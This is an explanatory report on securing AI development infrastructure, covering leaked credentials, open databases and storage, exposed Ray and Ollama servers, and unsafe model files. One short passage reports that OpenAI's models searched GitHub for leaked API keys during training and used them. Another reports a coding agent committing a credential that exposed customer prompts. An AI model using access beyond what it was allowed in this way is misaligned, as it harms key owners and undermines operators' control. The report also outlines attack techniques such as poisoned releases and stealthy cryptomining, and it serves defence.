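# Securing AI development infrastructure against misconfiguration and targeted attacks

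## What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

AI development infrastructure is the set of computers, cloud accounts, software and outside services that an organisation uses to build, test and run AI models. Protecting it means ensuring that only the right people can read its contents (confidentiality), that nobody alters them unnoticed (integrity), and that the people who work with them can access them (availability). *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) counts any condition that undermines one of these properties as a security issue, whether an adversary or an accident caused it. A storage folder that an engineer left public by mistake is therefore a security issue, just as a break-in is.

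Much of an AI developer's security work resembles that of any company that keeps data in the cloud. The most unusual thing an attacker could steal is the model itself. A language model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

### One model, from raw text to release

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language model into 32 stages. A new stage starts wherever there is a change in who can access the material, what material is exposed, or how people reach it. The scheme draws on earlier frameworks and published threats, not on measurements of attacks on working systems. Five broader steps are enough to show where the material is kept.

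The developer first collects data, using programs called crawlers to download web pages and adding licensed text, code and, where its terms allow, users' conversations with its earlier models. It keeps the crawlers' code in a repository, a shared store that holds every past version of each file. The collected text goes into object storage, a cloud service that holds files in containers called buckets and serves them to any person or program with permission. A crawler proves its permission with a secret, which is a password, key or token that lets anyone who has it into a system. Some keys work until somebody cancels them, while a short-lived credential is a token that the system issues for one job and that expires within minutes or hours.

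Next, engineers remove duplicates, spam and private details from the text. Many work in notebooks, which are web pages where a researcher writes code and runs it piece by piece on a remote machine. A token gives access to the notebook server, which often has its own storage keys. Outside labellers write sample answers or rank the model's answers on a vendor's website, so copies of the data are held outside the developer's accounts and protected by the vendor's passwords. Batzolis and colleagues distinguish between the two kinds of labelling because they need different security checks. A dishonest writer can plant bad instructions in the sample answers, whereas a dishonest ranker corrupts the preferences from which the model learns what counts as a good answer. Both commit data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves in a way they chose.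 A dataset's data custodian is the person or organisation that decides who may use it and is responsible for its integrity.

Training takes place on a GPU cluster, a large group of machines with graphics processors (GPUs), linked by a fast network and sharing storage. *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, divides such a cluster into four zones. Users log in through the access zone. The management zone holds the administrators' tools, including the scheduler, which decides which machine runs each job. The other two zones handle computing and data storage. Login keys and administrators' accounts give access to the cluster, and each job carries further keys for fetching code and data. A training job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights, so storage accumulates versions of the model long before release.

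An experiment tracker, such as MLflow, runs alongside the cluster and records the settings and results of every run. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that such services hold credentials as well as data. The settings also matter because whoever runs the training can influence the model's behaviour by tampering with its configuration, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers in machine learning, points out.

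To evaluate a model, the team loads a checkpoint onto an inference server, a program such as vLLM or Ollama that keeps the weights in memory and answers prompts. Staff and outside evaluators send it questions through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another, and each evaluator is identified by an API key. Models that act on computers also need test environments, which are isolated machines with imitation files, websites and tasks. These machines hold the test answers and records of red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), which a stranger could use to repeat attacks that worked.

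A developer releases software through a build pipeline, an automated system that tests, packages and publishes code. The pipeline usually holds credentials that let it read private repositories and write to the servers that customers use. It may also hold a signing key, which it uses to mark packages as genuine. Batzolis and colleagues describe how an intruder with access to the pipeline could put a poisoned model into the release, edit the tracker's records so that the model appears to have passed its tests, switch off the filters on its output and silence the alerts.

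Once the model is public, its servers collect new user conversations. Some of these become training data, along with anything a hostile user has typed into them. After the model is retired, keys to the old service may still work, and the abandoned weights may still contain extractable data.

### The assets and the harm

The damage depends on whether someone reads an asset, alters it or destroys it.

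| Asset | If an outsider reads it | If someone alters it | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Personal and licensed text leaks; rivals learn what went into the model | The model learns behaviour that an attacker chose | The team collects and cleans again, and some sources may be gone |
| User conversations | Private questions and business documents reach strangers | False feedback enters later training | Users lose their history; investigators lose a record of misuse |
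| Source code | Attackers can search it for flaws and forgotten keys | Hidden functions enter every program built from it | Work stops until engineers restore a copy |
| Secrets | The reader gains whatever access they carry | An attacker who replaces a key can lock its owner out | Jobs fail until staff issue new ones |
| Weights | The thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and retrain it to drop its refusals | The model may carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off | Training resumes from the last surviving checkpoint |
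| Research methods, such as training settings and unpublished results | A rival saves the cost of the experiments | Researchers build on false results | The team repeats the experiments |
| Test environments | Test answers spread and scores lose their meaning | An unsafe model passes | Release waits, or goes ahead untested |

These assets overlap. A secret is valuable only for the access it gives, so the seriousness of its theft depends on what it opens. Stolen weights can also expose data. The *SECURITY.md* file for PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, warns that outsiders can potentially recover sensitive training data from a model's weights, especially if the model fits its training examples too closely.

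Alteration is hard to notice, because nothing goes missing, and hard to undo. Batzolis and colleagues argue that a compromise during model development carries through into every later stage, and that controls added at deployment can seldom repair it. They reason from the structure of the process and report no experiment. Destruction can also be permanent, even when it results from a single mistaken deletion. Companies normally keep backups, but NIST observes that cluster operators often do not back up user data because there is so much of it.

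### Misconfiguration, opportunistic attack and targeted attack

A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system open or an account over-privileged (able to do more than its work requires), without any attacker having changed it. An opportunistic attack hits whatever the attacker happens to find open. In a targeted attack, the attacker has chosen a specific victim or asset and will spend effort to reach it. Machine learning papers also use "targeted" in another sense. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attack that focuses on one class or sample to make a model misclassify.

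Suppose a researcher publishes a notebook alongside a paper and overlooks a cloud key in one of its cells. The key belongs to a data-cleaning job, but the engineer who created it was in a hurry and let it read and write every bucket in the account and start new machines. Nobody has attacked anything yet, but this misconfiguration exposes the user conversations, training data and checkpoints to anyone who reads the notebook closely.

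Then a program that searches public files for key-like strings finds the key. The program's owner, who has never heard of the company, uses the key to start forty machines that mine cryptocurrency, and the company gets the bill. Another finder might have emptied the buckets and demanded money for a copy. Either would be an opportunistic attack.

Meanwhile, a group that wants this company's next model has been reading everything its staff publish. It finds the same key and copies a checkpoint over several weeks, without starting any machines or deleting anything. It also finds the password to the experiment tracker in a configuration file, and a token for the build pipeline in the tracker. Moving from the first compromised machine or account to others is called lateral movement. Once an intruder has done this, cancelling the original key no longer shuts them out.

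Least privilege, the principle of giving each person or program only the access its task needs, would have helped in every version of the story. A key that opened only two buckets of web text would have been of little use to the miner or the thieves. It would also have spared the company from having to tell the two intrusions apart on the first day, which is difficult because both appear in the logs as a valid key used from an unfamiliar address.

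The attackers that Batzolis and colleagues list include insiders, such as a compromised data labeller; intermediaries, who run model-sharing sites or maintain software libraries; and ordinary users, who abuse an interface they are entitled to use. On the source of targeted attacks, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, who gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. That ranking reflects the experts' concern and is only weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Some of the paper's contributors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. The research institute RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5),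 and sets security levels SL1 to SL5 for the matching defences.

### Why ordinary company defences fit badly

Several common protections for office computers are hard to apply on a training cluster. In *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, a draft of NIST's security controls for clusters, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) ask for a second login factor, such as a code on a phone, at the entrance but would allow users to move between machines inside without one. They say that encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet, that a list of approved programs may be impossible to keep current where users write their own, and that scanning all shared storage for malicious software is often infeasible. The final version, published in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), adapts 60 standard controls to clusters and lists the training of AI models among the reasons for doing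 so.

A break-in that would expose one laptop in an office can expose everything in an AI cluster, partly because of the cluster's size. Its storage often runs to petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and many machines attach to the same file system so that they can read it at full speed. NIST warns that a hostile machine that manages to attach has complete control of all the data there. Depending on the configuration, an attacker who gains "root", the administrator's unlimited rights, on one computing machine may also have it on every other machine in the cluster.

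The people who use these machines also need unusual freedom. According to MIT LLSC's *Enhanced User Separation* (2024), slides from a university supercomputing centre, every cluster user is a software developer, but most are experts in something else, and their early code has bugs and no security. A researcher investigating odd behaviour may want to search the whole training set, compare several checkpoints and read a colleague's runs, without knowing beforehand which of these will matter. Least privilege therefore slows a researcher's work in a way that it does not slow a payroll clerk's. NIST's and MIT's guidance grew out of scientific clusters that many projects share. A company that trains its own models on its own machines has fewer unrelated users on them, but perhaps more to lose to a single intruder. NIST does, however, consider the login machines similar enough to ordinary servers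 for general security tools to protect them.

Much of the software is new and was written for networks where every user is trusted. One example is Ray, a framework that spreads a job over many machines. Ray's *Security* states that anyone who can reach the ports of certain services (a port is a numbered network entrance to a program) can run any code on the cluster, and that isolation must come from outside Ray. Ray's developers have since added login tokens to supplement a closed network. vLLM's *Security* similarly warns that traffic between vLLM's machines is insecure by default, partly because PyTorch's communication features omit authorisation for the sake of speed. Such defaults leave servers open as soon as someone connects them to the internet. Conventional scanners may not help, because Yang and colleagues report that they lack entries for many of these programs and cannot compare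 version labels such as "b7824". The team has an interest in reporting this gap because it works at Tencent on a scanner meant to fill it, but anyone can check the version labels.

Finally, a model file can be a program. Pickle, an older format for saving objects in the Python programming language, allows a file to contain instructions that run when somebody loads it. Hugging Face, which hosts a large public site for sharing models, developed the safetensors format, which prevents this, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) also considers files that cause harm later, when the model answers a prompt or is trained further, and that arrive through a public site under a respectable name or by private message. A supply-chain attack is one that reaches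 its victims through a package, tool, model file or vendor they trust.

PyTorch has a restricted mode that loads only a model's weights, but *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) describes a flaw through which a crafted file could corrupt memory even in that mode, and potentially run code. A researcher who downloads a stranger's model for a quick comparison may therefore be running the stranger's code on a machine that has access to the training data and the researcher's own keys.

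## Finding and revoking leaked credentials

Keys like the one in the published notebook reach the public internet millions of times a year. The company that published the notebook needed to cancel the key at the cloud service that issued it, because deleting the notebook would not have protected the company.

### Where secrets leak

Programmers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, save their work in commits, each of which records a set of changes. If a commit includes a key, deleting it in the next commit removes it only from the current version, because the repository keeps the old one. A fork, a copy of the repository under another account, may keep the key too. Developers can overwrite a repository's history, but a public project called GitHub Archive logs even the commits they try to erase. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the researcher Sharon Brizinov searched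 every such overwrite since 2020 and found secrets that earned $25,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws.

Other leaks happen outside the company's own repositories. Staff can expose keys in code they post to personal accounts or in short snippets, which GitHub calls gists. A build pipeline can print a key into its log. Engineers also copy keys into container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, searched for privately run code servers and image stores that anyone could read without logging in (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). It found 80,000 secrets there, about 10,000 of which still worked. Some owners soon closed their image stores to the public, but in several cases the leaked keys remained valid.

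Keys also enter programs during the build, and scanning the source repository misses these. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the home pages of about 10 million websites as loaded in a browser and confirmed 1,748 working keys for 14 services. Most were in JavaScript, the code a page runs in the visitor's browser, and 62% of those exposures were in files that build tools had assembled from many smaller ones.

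In 2025, 32.2% of the internal repositories that GitGuardian monitored contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. About 28% of the incidents it recorded inside companies arose entirely outside code, in chat, ticket and document systems, where people paste keys while fixing something urgent.

AI tools have added new places to look for leaked credentials. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) describes an investigation by the security company Apiiro into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a user tells the agent not to ask again about a command, it saves the approved command, which may contain a password. Apiiro found such secrets in 1,994 public repositories.

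### The Forbes AI 50 study

In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published *Exposure Report*, a search for leaks at the private companies on the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of prominent AI start-ups. Wiz's researchers scanned complete commit histories, forks, deleted forks, build logs and gists. To look beyond the companies' official accounts, they started with the public members of each company's GitHub organisation and added followers, code contributors and people whose profiles mentioned the company. They then checked which of these people belonged to the company. They also searched for key formats that ordinary scanners often miss, such as those of the experiment tracker Weights & Biases.

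Wiz found verified leaks at roughly 30 companies, or 65% of those with a GitHub presence. "Verified" usually means that a scanner has tried the key on the service that issued it and the service has accepted it, though Wiz does not describe its own test. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 organisation members, so its secret must have been elsewhere, perhaps in an employee's account. Wiz found no leaks at another company with 60 public repositories and 28 members. It infers that this company manages its secrets well, which is plausible but rests on one case seen from outside.

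Some of the keys exposed valuable assets. At one company, which Wiz does not name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about a thousand private models, and employees' Weights & Biases keys revealed the training data for many of those models. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, had leaked keys for managing its account on its own monitoring service. ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, had left a key for its own service in a plain-text settings file. Both companies fixed their leaks promptly. But almost half of Wiz's warnings did not reach the company or got no reply, and many companies had no official channel for such reports.

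Wiz has a commercial interest in these results, and *Secrets Found. Owners Identified. Issues Fixed* (Sukonik and Ghalleb, 2025) advertises its service for finding and repairing exposed secrets. The named cases are hard to dismiss, but the 65% figure supports only limited conclusions. It counts a company with one minor key the same as a company whose models were open to strangers. The sample leaves out large public companies and start-ups without a GitHub presence, and Wiz did not scan similar companies in other industries, so the study cannot show that AI companies are more careless than others. It also does not show whether any attacker found the keys first.

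### How many keys leak

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. They included 1,275,105 keys for AI services, up 81% from 2024. About 113,000 of these were for DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer whose keys became common before many protective tools could detect them.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle keys, calls GitGuardian's yearly total "a vendor measurement, not a census". The total depends on what the detectors cover and how they treat duplicates, and a detected key may no longer work. GitGuardian originally reported 23.77 million secrets for 2024, but has since re-scanned earlier years with a stricter filter for false alarms, and the 34% rise implies a revised 2024 total of about 21.4 million. Public commits grew by 43% in 2025, faster than the secrets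 in them. The volume of leaks is rising, but these figures do not show that the average commit has become riskier.

Coding agents seem to have made leaks more common for a time. According to GitGuardian, commits that Claude Code co-wrote leaked secrets at about twice the general rate over 2025 as a whole, but by December their rate had fallen to that of human programmers.

Counts of leaked keys that still work are smaller but more worrying. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) covers the 224 million public repositories in The Stack v3, a collection of code for training language models. In July 2026 the company, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, tested the keys and found that 543,699 worked. Half of these had been public for more than 784 days. The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories*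 (2026) reports that a scan of Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, also found working keys for DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's cloud.

AI developers collect other people's keys when they collect training data. In *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) reports a scan of 400 terabytes of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The scan found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages, and one key appeared 57,029 times. Despite the title, Leon did not have DeepSeek's own dataset, and developers normally filter the archive before using it, so some of these keys may never have reached a model. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that a later scan by the same company, covering every public dataset on Hugging Face, found 221,303 working credentials.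 Many opened only small practice databases, but 223 were GitHub tokens that allowed their holder to change code. Someone had pasted one cloud key into a chatbot, the conversation had entered a public dataset, and other users had copied that dataset about 18 times.

*Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) explains that a model may memorise a key that recurs in its training data. Leon also suspects, but did not test, that models learn from such examples to write keys directly into code. Either concern is a reason for a data custodian to scan for keys and remove them before training.

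In LLMjacking, criminals use a stolen key to sell other people access to an AI service, as SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data* explains. The key's owner pays for the buyers' use, and SC Media UK's *Common Crawl LLM Training Dataset Exposes Thousands of API Keys, Passwords* adds that buyers can use this access to produce malicious material covertly. AI models have also used leaked keys. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its models had searched GitHub for them during training and used them, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*.

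### From discovery to repair

Leaks are easiest to stop at the commit. A small program on the developer's machine can check each commit for strings that look like keys, and GitHub can refuse an upload that contains one. This GitHub feature, called push protection, has been on by default for public repositories since February 2024. Truffle Security estimates that it roughly halves the leak rate for the key formats it covers. But developers can override it, and 51.8% of the working keys in The Stack v3 had formats that the default settings let through. Covering every format is difficult because secret and public keys can look alike. For example, Google Maps keys, which are meant to appear in public web pages, start with the same characters as keys for Google's Gemini models, which can run up charges if leaked. Blocking that format would stop legitimate uploads.

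The company should then scan everything already published or shared, including old commits, forks, logs, images and chat. Wiz's method shows how wide this search must be, but a company cannot search staff accounts it does not know about. Scanning can also produce many false alarms. In the study by Demir and colleagues, TruffleHog found about 2 million candidate keys for the 14 services, but fewer than one in a thousand worked. Nearly all the false alarms came from GitHub's older token format, which looks like many harmless web identifiers. The scanner can also miss a key that a program encrypts or assembles from fragments.

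The team then tests whether each key works. For a key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a scanner can ask AWS which account the key belongs to without opening any data. A successful answer also helps the team find the owner. A key that can't be tested may still be dangerous. For example, a private key or database password may work only inside the company's network, where an outside scanner cannot try it. GitGuardian says that a company that acts only on keys confirmed as working will miss 46% of critical secrets, because many services offer no suitable test. The exact share deserves caution, because GitGuardian decides which secrets are critical using a scoring system that it sells. Some working keys open only an empty test account. A team should cancel any key that has been public, and use the test to decide which to cancel first.

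Revoking a leaked key, which means cancelling it at the service that issued it, ends the access it gives, but owners often skip this step. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of websites where they had found keys. Within 14 days, the number of keys exposed on those sites had fallen by half, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. Some owners may have thought that removing the key was enough, and others may have used the same key elsewhere and feared breaking something. GitGuardian found that more than 64% of the leaked keys it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

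Sometimes the warning reaches the wrong person. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a technical employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had exposed a key in a GitHub repository. Some of the models accessible with the key seemed to be custom-made for working with internal data from Musk's other companies. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, the key gave access to about 60 private models, some of them apparently unreleased. GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key kept working for 59 days, until GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team on 30 April. Kenst (2026), in *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own*, describes a misdirected warning that he passed on. OpenAI wrote to him because one of its models had used an exposed key for Mailinator, an email-testing service for which he did some outside work.

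The service that issued a key can cancel it without waiting for the customer. GitHub forwards many leaked keys to their issuers so they can cancel them, but Truffle Security notes that GitHub does not require issuers to act. Cancelling a key immediately may break a customer's working system, but waiting gives attackers more time to use it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers hijacked a software release using a leaked key that nobody had revoked.

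In routine rotation, the planned replacement of keys, engineers can install the new key before cancelling the old one. After a public leak, they should normally cancel the old key first and accept that some jobs will fail until they have the new key. Engineers may struggle to find every job that needs it. GitGuardian analysed data that malware had stolen from 6,943 machines and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. The new key can also leak. Demir and colleagues found 706 exposed keys on the websites two weeks after their emails and 1,019 after six months, and thought that the owners had probably put keys back by accident.

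Next, someone has to read the access logs to learn how the key was used while it was public. They should start from the day of the leak, since an intruder may have arrived long before the company noticed. A recent experiment shows how quickly intruders can act. From July to November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore sent AI services nearly 2 million prompts containing decoy secrets. He sent each decoy only once, so any attempt to use it revealed which service had leaked it (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Moore concluded that intruders had breached three providers. McDaniel (2026), who works for GitGuardian, reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that someone tested the stolen AWS keys within hours.

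Cloud services often record changes to an account by default but record reads of individual files only if the customer has turned that on. Without records of file reads, the company cannot rule out that somebody copied the data. An intruder may also have created another key or account that still works after the company revokes the leaked key.

Stolen files can contain more keys. In November 2026 the cloud company Together AI told customers about such a case (*Security event*, 2026). One of its coding agents had committed a credential to a public repository, which gave access to a private collection of customers' prompts (Faisal, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, 2026). An outsider downloaded the prompts, including five decoys planted by security researchers, and then tried secrets found in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential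 exposed stored prompt samples*. Revoking Together AI's own credential could not protect the customers whose secrets were in the prompts, so they had to revoke those secrets themselves.

The last step is to remove the cause of the leak, so that the replacement key does not leak in the same way. Engineers can put keys in a secrets manager, a service that stores them and hands them to a program when it runs, and can correct the build setting that copied a key into a public web page. Sometimes people leak keys by following instructions. GitGuardian points out that popular guides for connecting language models to outside tools tell readers to write keys into a settings file, and it found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub. A secrets manager does not help once somebody copies a key out of it. Only 4% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data involved a secret that appeared both in code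 and in chat or similar tools, so the company suspects that many teams keep keys out of their code but paste them into messages.

### Credentials that expire by themselves

A short-lived credential limits the damage even when all of these steps fail. If an engineer commits a permanent key and the company finds it after 90 days, a thief could have used it for all 90 days. If the engineer had instead committed a token that expires an hour after it is issued, a thief could have used it for at most an hour, even if the company never noticed the leak.

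The risk shrinks by less than 2,160-fold, because a program that watches for new keys may use one within minutes, and an hour may be long enough to copy a small dataset. Short-lived tokens help most with the old leaks that scanners find in commit histories, images and training data. At 784 days, the median age in Truffle Security's scan, a permanent key has been available for 18,816 hours, while a one-hour token worked for only the first hour.

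To use such tokens, a job must prove its identity without holding a permanent key. An administrator creates an identity for the job, such as "data cleaning", and lists what that identity may do. When the job starts, the cloud platform gives it a signed statement of which job it is and where it is running. The job sends this statement to the cloud's token service, which checks the signature, confirms that the job may use the identity and returns a token that expires in, say, an hour. The job presents the token when it reads from storage and requests another before the hour ends. Engineers never see a key that they could paste into a notebook. A build pipeline that runs outside the cloud can do the same if the cloud accepts the pipeline operator's signature. GitGuardian recommends SPIFFE, an open standard for such identities that works across platforms.

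An intruder who controls the job can request new tokens for as long as the intrusion lasts. If the job's identity has too many permissions, the intruder could delete every checkpoint within a token's one-hour lifetime, so least privilege still matters. Administrators can also make mistakes in the rules for issuing tokens. If a rule accepts any repository on GitHub instead of one named repository, a stranger can run their own job and receive a valid token.

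Some outside services accept only permanent keys, which the company must still store, replace and track. That work is easy to neglect. In GitGuardian's data from customers of its service for managing machine credentials, 60.4% of the problems it flagged were keys overdue for replacement.

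## Closing open databases, storage and servers

AI developers have also left databases, storage buckets and model servers open to anyone who knew the address. Revoking credentials doesn't protect these systems because they don't require any. Someone has to find each open system and change its settings, preferably before an outsider finds it.

News reports often use "leak" for three situations that call for different responses. Exposure means an outsider could have read or changed something. Proven access means there is evidence that someone did, even if only the researcher who reported the problem. Proven harm means someone then suffered a loss, such as stolen computing time or misuse of private data. An outside researcher can usually establish only the exposure and their own access, because the owner holds the records of other visitors.

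### Four exposures at AI companies

In January 2025 Wiz examined the internet-facing systems of DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just become famous. Wiz's researchers found about 30 subdomains, which are named addresses under a company's main one, and most led to harmless pages such as the chatbot and its documentation. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, but the researchers also tried others. Within minutes of starting the search, they found a database that required no password, reachable through ports 8123 and 9000 on two of the subdomains.

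A single command typed into a browser listed the tables in DeepSeek's database. One table held more than a million log entries, with users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of internal services. Visitors could run any command, so an attacker could have read, changed or deleted the logs, and might have been able to open other files on the server. Wiz says it only listed what was there. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz's warning, though this could not make the keys in the logs safe again. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, but the exposure may have begun earlier or later, and Wiz does not say whether anyone else got in. DeepSeek could have found the database as Wiz did, by trying every port on each of its addresses from a computer outside the company.

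A port scan would not have caught Anthropic's exposure of March 2026, because the system involved was meant to accept public requests. Anthropic prepared its web pages in an outside company's content management system. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that every file staff uploaded was public unless someone marked it private, and that staff had not marked some of the drafts. Anyone who knew how to write the request could list the system's files and open them. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge who reviewed the material for Fortune magazine, counted nearly 3,000 files that had never appeared on the company's news or research pages.

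Many of the files in Anthropic's publicly accessible store were leftover banners and logos. Others described an unreleased model and a private retreat for European chief executives, and the title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic closed the store after Fortune contacted it, blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that the drafts involved no customer data or AI systems. Journalists and researchers did read the files, but the known harm is modest, in that Anthropic lost control over when it announced a model. Someone could have caught the error by uploading a dummy draft and requesting it from a logged-out browser.

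Five days later, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code by mistake. The company distributes the program through npm, a public site from which developers install software packages. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one release included the original code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, as well as the finished version that computers run. A post on X drew attention to it, and outsiders were soon studying the code, though they could not change Anthropic's own copy. The release did not include the model's weights, and Anthropic said it contained no customer data or credentials. Competitors could learn from the code how the agent works, but Nolan cites no case of one doing so.

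Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards had a gap, because the release went through them and still contained the source code. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025. Automatically checking each finished package against a list of the files it should contain would probably have stopped both releases.

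The largest of the four exposures by volume was at 302.ai, which gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other models through a single service. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported finding one of the company's Microsoft Azure storage buckets open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, totaling 22.72 terabytes. Most of the data was images, video and audio, but the bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth. Another 26,000 compressed archives contained conversations and files users had attached to them. Some material came from businesses, including customer-support chats from a maker of sex dolls and documents about language model research.

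Cybernews could not tell how the bucket had been left open but thought it was probably an accident. 302.ai took the data offline after the researchers contacted the company. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied the files, but outsiders seldom see a bucket's access records, so the files may still have been copied. It is also unclear from the report whether a stranger could have changed them. A request to list the bucket's contents without credentials would have revealed the problem.

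Microsoft's AI researchers made a similar mistake when they published a link to Azure storage to share material for training image-recognition models. The link gave access to far more than that material. The storage held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords and more than 30,000 internal chat messages, according to TechRadar's *Bad news*. Wiz found the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data (Fortune, 2023).

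None of these accounts gives a start date for the exposure. As far as they show, an outsider noticed each exposure before the company did.

### Software that expects a closed network

The four companies made different mistakes, but it is easy to leave a server open when its AI software trusts everyone on the network. Unless the operator closes off that network, the server is open even though the software is working as designed, as Hammouchi and Lenzini point out in *InferD* (2026).

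Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machine, by default listens on an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. Someone who wants to share the model with colleagues has to change this address, and the instructions in Ollama's documentation are to set it to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on every network the computer belongs to. If one of those networks is the internet, strangers can use the model too, because Ollama does not require a password. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes Ollama as public by default. Hammouchi and Lenzini's account is more exact and makes the operator's mistake easier to understand, because the operator exposed the model to the internet by following the instructions for sharing it with an office.

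Containers cause similar accidents. A program inside a container often has to listen on all the container's addresses to be reachable from outside, and the operator then forwards a port from the host machine. A developer who considers the service "local" may not realise that the forwarded port is open to the internet. Hou and colleagues also blame tools that leave their login features off or explain them badly.

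An open Ray cluster is more dangerous than an open Ollama server because, according to Ray's own documentation, a stranger can run any code on it. Ray's dashboard accepts jobs on port 8265 without a login. Ray's developers argue, reasonably, that a firewall should keep strangers out. Security databases list the missing login as a flaw, CVE-2023-48022, but mark it as disputed, so a scanner or security team may ignore it.

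### Attacks on open Ray clusters

The evidence here shows harm as well as exposure. Attackers have used the Ray flaw since September 2023, according to the *IronErn440* entry in Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it. The security company Oligo described a first campaign in March 2024 and found a larger one in early November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributes the larger campaign to the same flaw.

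The attacker looks for clusters that answer on port 8265 and submits a job, as a legitimate user would. The job downloads scripts from public code-hosting sites and uses Ray's own scheduling features to spread them to the cluster's other machines. The scripts mine cryptocurrency on the graphics processors, shut down rival miners, and fetch updates every 15 minutes. They keep processor use below 60% so the owner is less likely to notice. The captured cluster also searches for other open clusters and infects them. FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) adds that the attackers in some cases stole data, and that they used the machines to flood other organisations' websites with traffic.

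Estimates of how many clusters are at risk differ widely. According to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* puts the figure at just over 5,000 machines. Some of the gap may come from what each search counted as a Ray server, and a cluster can contain many servers. Both figures measure exposure, not how many machines the attackers controlled. The campaign was still running in November 2025, after GitLab and GitHub had removed accounts it used.

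### Counting open model servers

Hou and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to measure the problem. They chose 15 programs for running or building on language models and worked out how to recognise each from outside, for instance by its usual port or web page title. They then searched FOFA, a commercial index of internet-connected devices, and had found 320,102 services by 20 April 2025.

That number counts services that an outsider could reach, many of which require a login. To estimate how many did not, the researchers sent requests without credentials to a random sample of services for each of 13 programs, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The results varied greatly between programs.

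| Program | Use | Services found | Services tested | Answered without a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models | 155,423 | 384 | 80% |
| Open WebUI | Chat page for models | 37,242 | 381 | 0.5% |
| Jan | Chat page for models | 28,445 | 380 | 1.3% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Writing and running code | 24,531 | 379 | 14% |
| ComfyUI | Generating images | 15,219 | 375 | 11% |
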